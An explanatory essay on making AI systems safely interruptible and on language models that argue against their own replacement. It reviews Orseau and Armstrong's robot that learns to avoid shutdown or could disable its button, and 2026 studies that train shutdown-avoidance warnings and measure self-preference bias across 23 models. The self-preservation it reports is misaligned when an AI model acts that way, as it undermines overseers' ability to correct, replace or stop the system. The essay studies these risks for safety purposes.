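*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot then gets no reward, so outdoor work averages about 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

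A learning system is safely interruptible, roughly speaking, if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should neither avoid nor seek them, and should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. When someone interrupts it, a separate set of instructions takes control of its actions, so that the interruption doesn't appear to be part of the task.

Whether this works depends on how the system learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a standard method called Q-learning can be safely interruptible, because it bases the value of each action on the best action the robot could take next. A similar method, Sarsa, needs a small change to be safely interruptible, because it uses the action the robot actually took next, even if the button forced it.

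The proof has a catch for anyone who wants a dependable button. The robot still has to explore enough to learn, so early in training the button must sometimes have no effect. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that it works is:

1 − c ÷ √n

Here n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Those failure rates may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, add that engineers must find a slow enough schedule by experiment. They propose switching an interrupted robot's sensors to a simulated world, where it keeps earning reward while a person moves its body to safety.

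Being stopped can't teach a model to resist if it no longer learns. In Riedl and Harrison's example, a simple program that had finished training kept returning to its task and never disabled the button, although interruptions cut its reward from 9,967 to 5,655. Such a model could still have learned to resist during training.

None of this makes stopping physically safe. The designers have to supply the instructions that the button triggers, and the definition of safe interruptibility allows any instructions at all. A car that halts in the middle lane of a freeway could meet the definition, as could one that pulls onto the shoulder. Riedl and Harrison's button freezes the machine and lets a person drive it away by remote control, which is safe only if freezing is safe and somebody is ready to take the controls.

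The two goals can even conflict. A system that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no incentive to stay where an interruption would be easy. A self-driving car, for example, might not keep the gap beside it that it would need to reach the shoulder. Engineers have to add that requirement separately. Sha's design does so by rejecting any command from which the simple controller couldn't recover.

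People can still depend on an AI that cooperates with being shut down. Conitzer explores giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it became capable enough to escape its restrictions. Conitzer worries that people might come to rely on such an AI for years before it found a way to shut itself down. They would then need a fallback just as badly as if they had shut it down themselves. An older version might soon stop too, if the first one had learned how from a widely publicised discovery.

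### When an AI argues against its own removal

People deciding whether to remove an AI may well ask it for advice, and it may warn them that the change is risky. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small language model to give such warnings as a form of shutdown avoidance. Their scoring guide counts appeals to transition risk, money already spent and lost institutional memory as avoidance. A response that suggests running two systems in parallel, or revisiting the question next quarter, can score 75 out of 100.

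That is reasonable for an experiment on a model's habits, but it would be dangerous as a rule for real decisions, because transition risks are often real. A hospital that replaces its deterioration alerts, for example, should normally run the old and new systems side by side for a while. The guide scores what the AI writes and can't be used to establish whether the risk exists.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI depends on its own role in the decision. They gave 23 language models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model faced every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The scores did not change between the two roles, so a consistent model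 would make the same recommendation in both.

Thirteen of the 23 models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40% of the decisions. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models' answers often included switching costs and operational risks when the model was the system in use, but dismissed the same concerns when it was the proposed replacement. The bias was strongest when the replacement led by less than two percentage points, where either choice was defensible. Longer reasoning reduced the bias in one open model, whose rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

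These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Some may also have been playing the role they were given rather than showing a general tendency to preserve themselves. Either way, an organisation shouldn't treat such a model's advice about its own replacement as neutral.

A biased adviser can still be right, so the organisation also has to check whether the objection is correct. For example, in one of Kane and colleagues' training examples, a software company with six months of money left wants to drop an AI tool that writes documentation and costs $95,000 a year. The response written to illustrate avoidance warns that engineers would instead spend 8 to 12 hours a week on the work, which would cost about $180,000 a year.

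Someone would have to write the documentation. But the user never supplied those hours, and the weekly costs in the response imply that an engineer's time is worth $400 an hour. At $150 an hour, the work would cost $62,000 to $94,000 a year, slightly less than the tool. The company could settle the question by checking its payroll and timing a few engineers for a week.

The best evidence of whether a safety-critical AI can be withdrawn is a trial stop, which should be longer if the planned withdrawal is longer. The organisation should ask the AI for a specific prediction, such as how many emergency calls will wait longer than 15 seconds if it is off for one night. It should get a separate estimate from the staff who would do the work, then switch the model off at one site with extra people standing by. If the AI predicted 40 delayed calls and there were two, its next warning deserves less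 weight. If there were 45, the risk is real, regardless of why the AI gave the warning.

The organisation should also ask the AI what would make removal safe. A useful answer would include conditions that people can meet, such as 12 more call-takers or a tested radio link. If people meet every condition and the AI keeps adding more, it is probably not giving honest advice about the transition.

Developers can test directly for a habit of arguing against shutdown. Kane and colleagues retrained a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of such arguments. A model that already had the habit learned from the examples faster than a similar model without it, even though ordinary questioning couldn't tell the two apart. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it can reveal a model's tendency but not whether a particular warning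 is true.

All of this takes time, so an organisation should collect the predictions and run the trials before anyone plans a removal. Otherwise, the AI's own estimate of the harm may be the only one available in an emergency.
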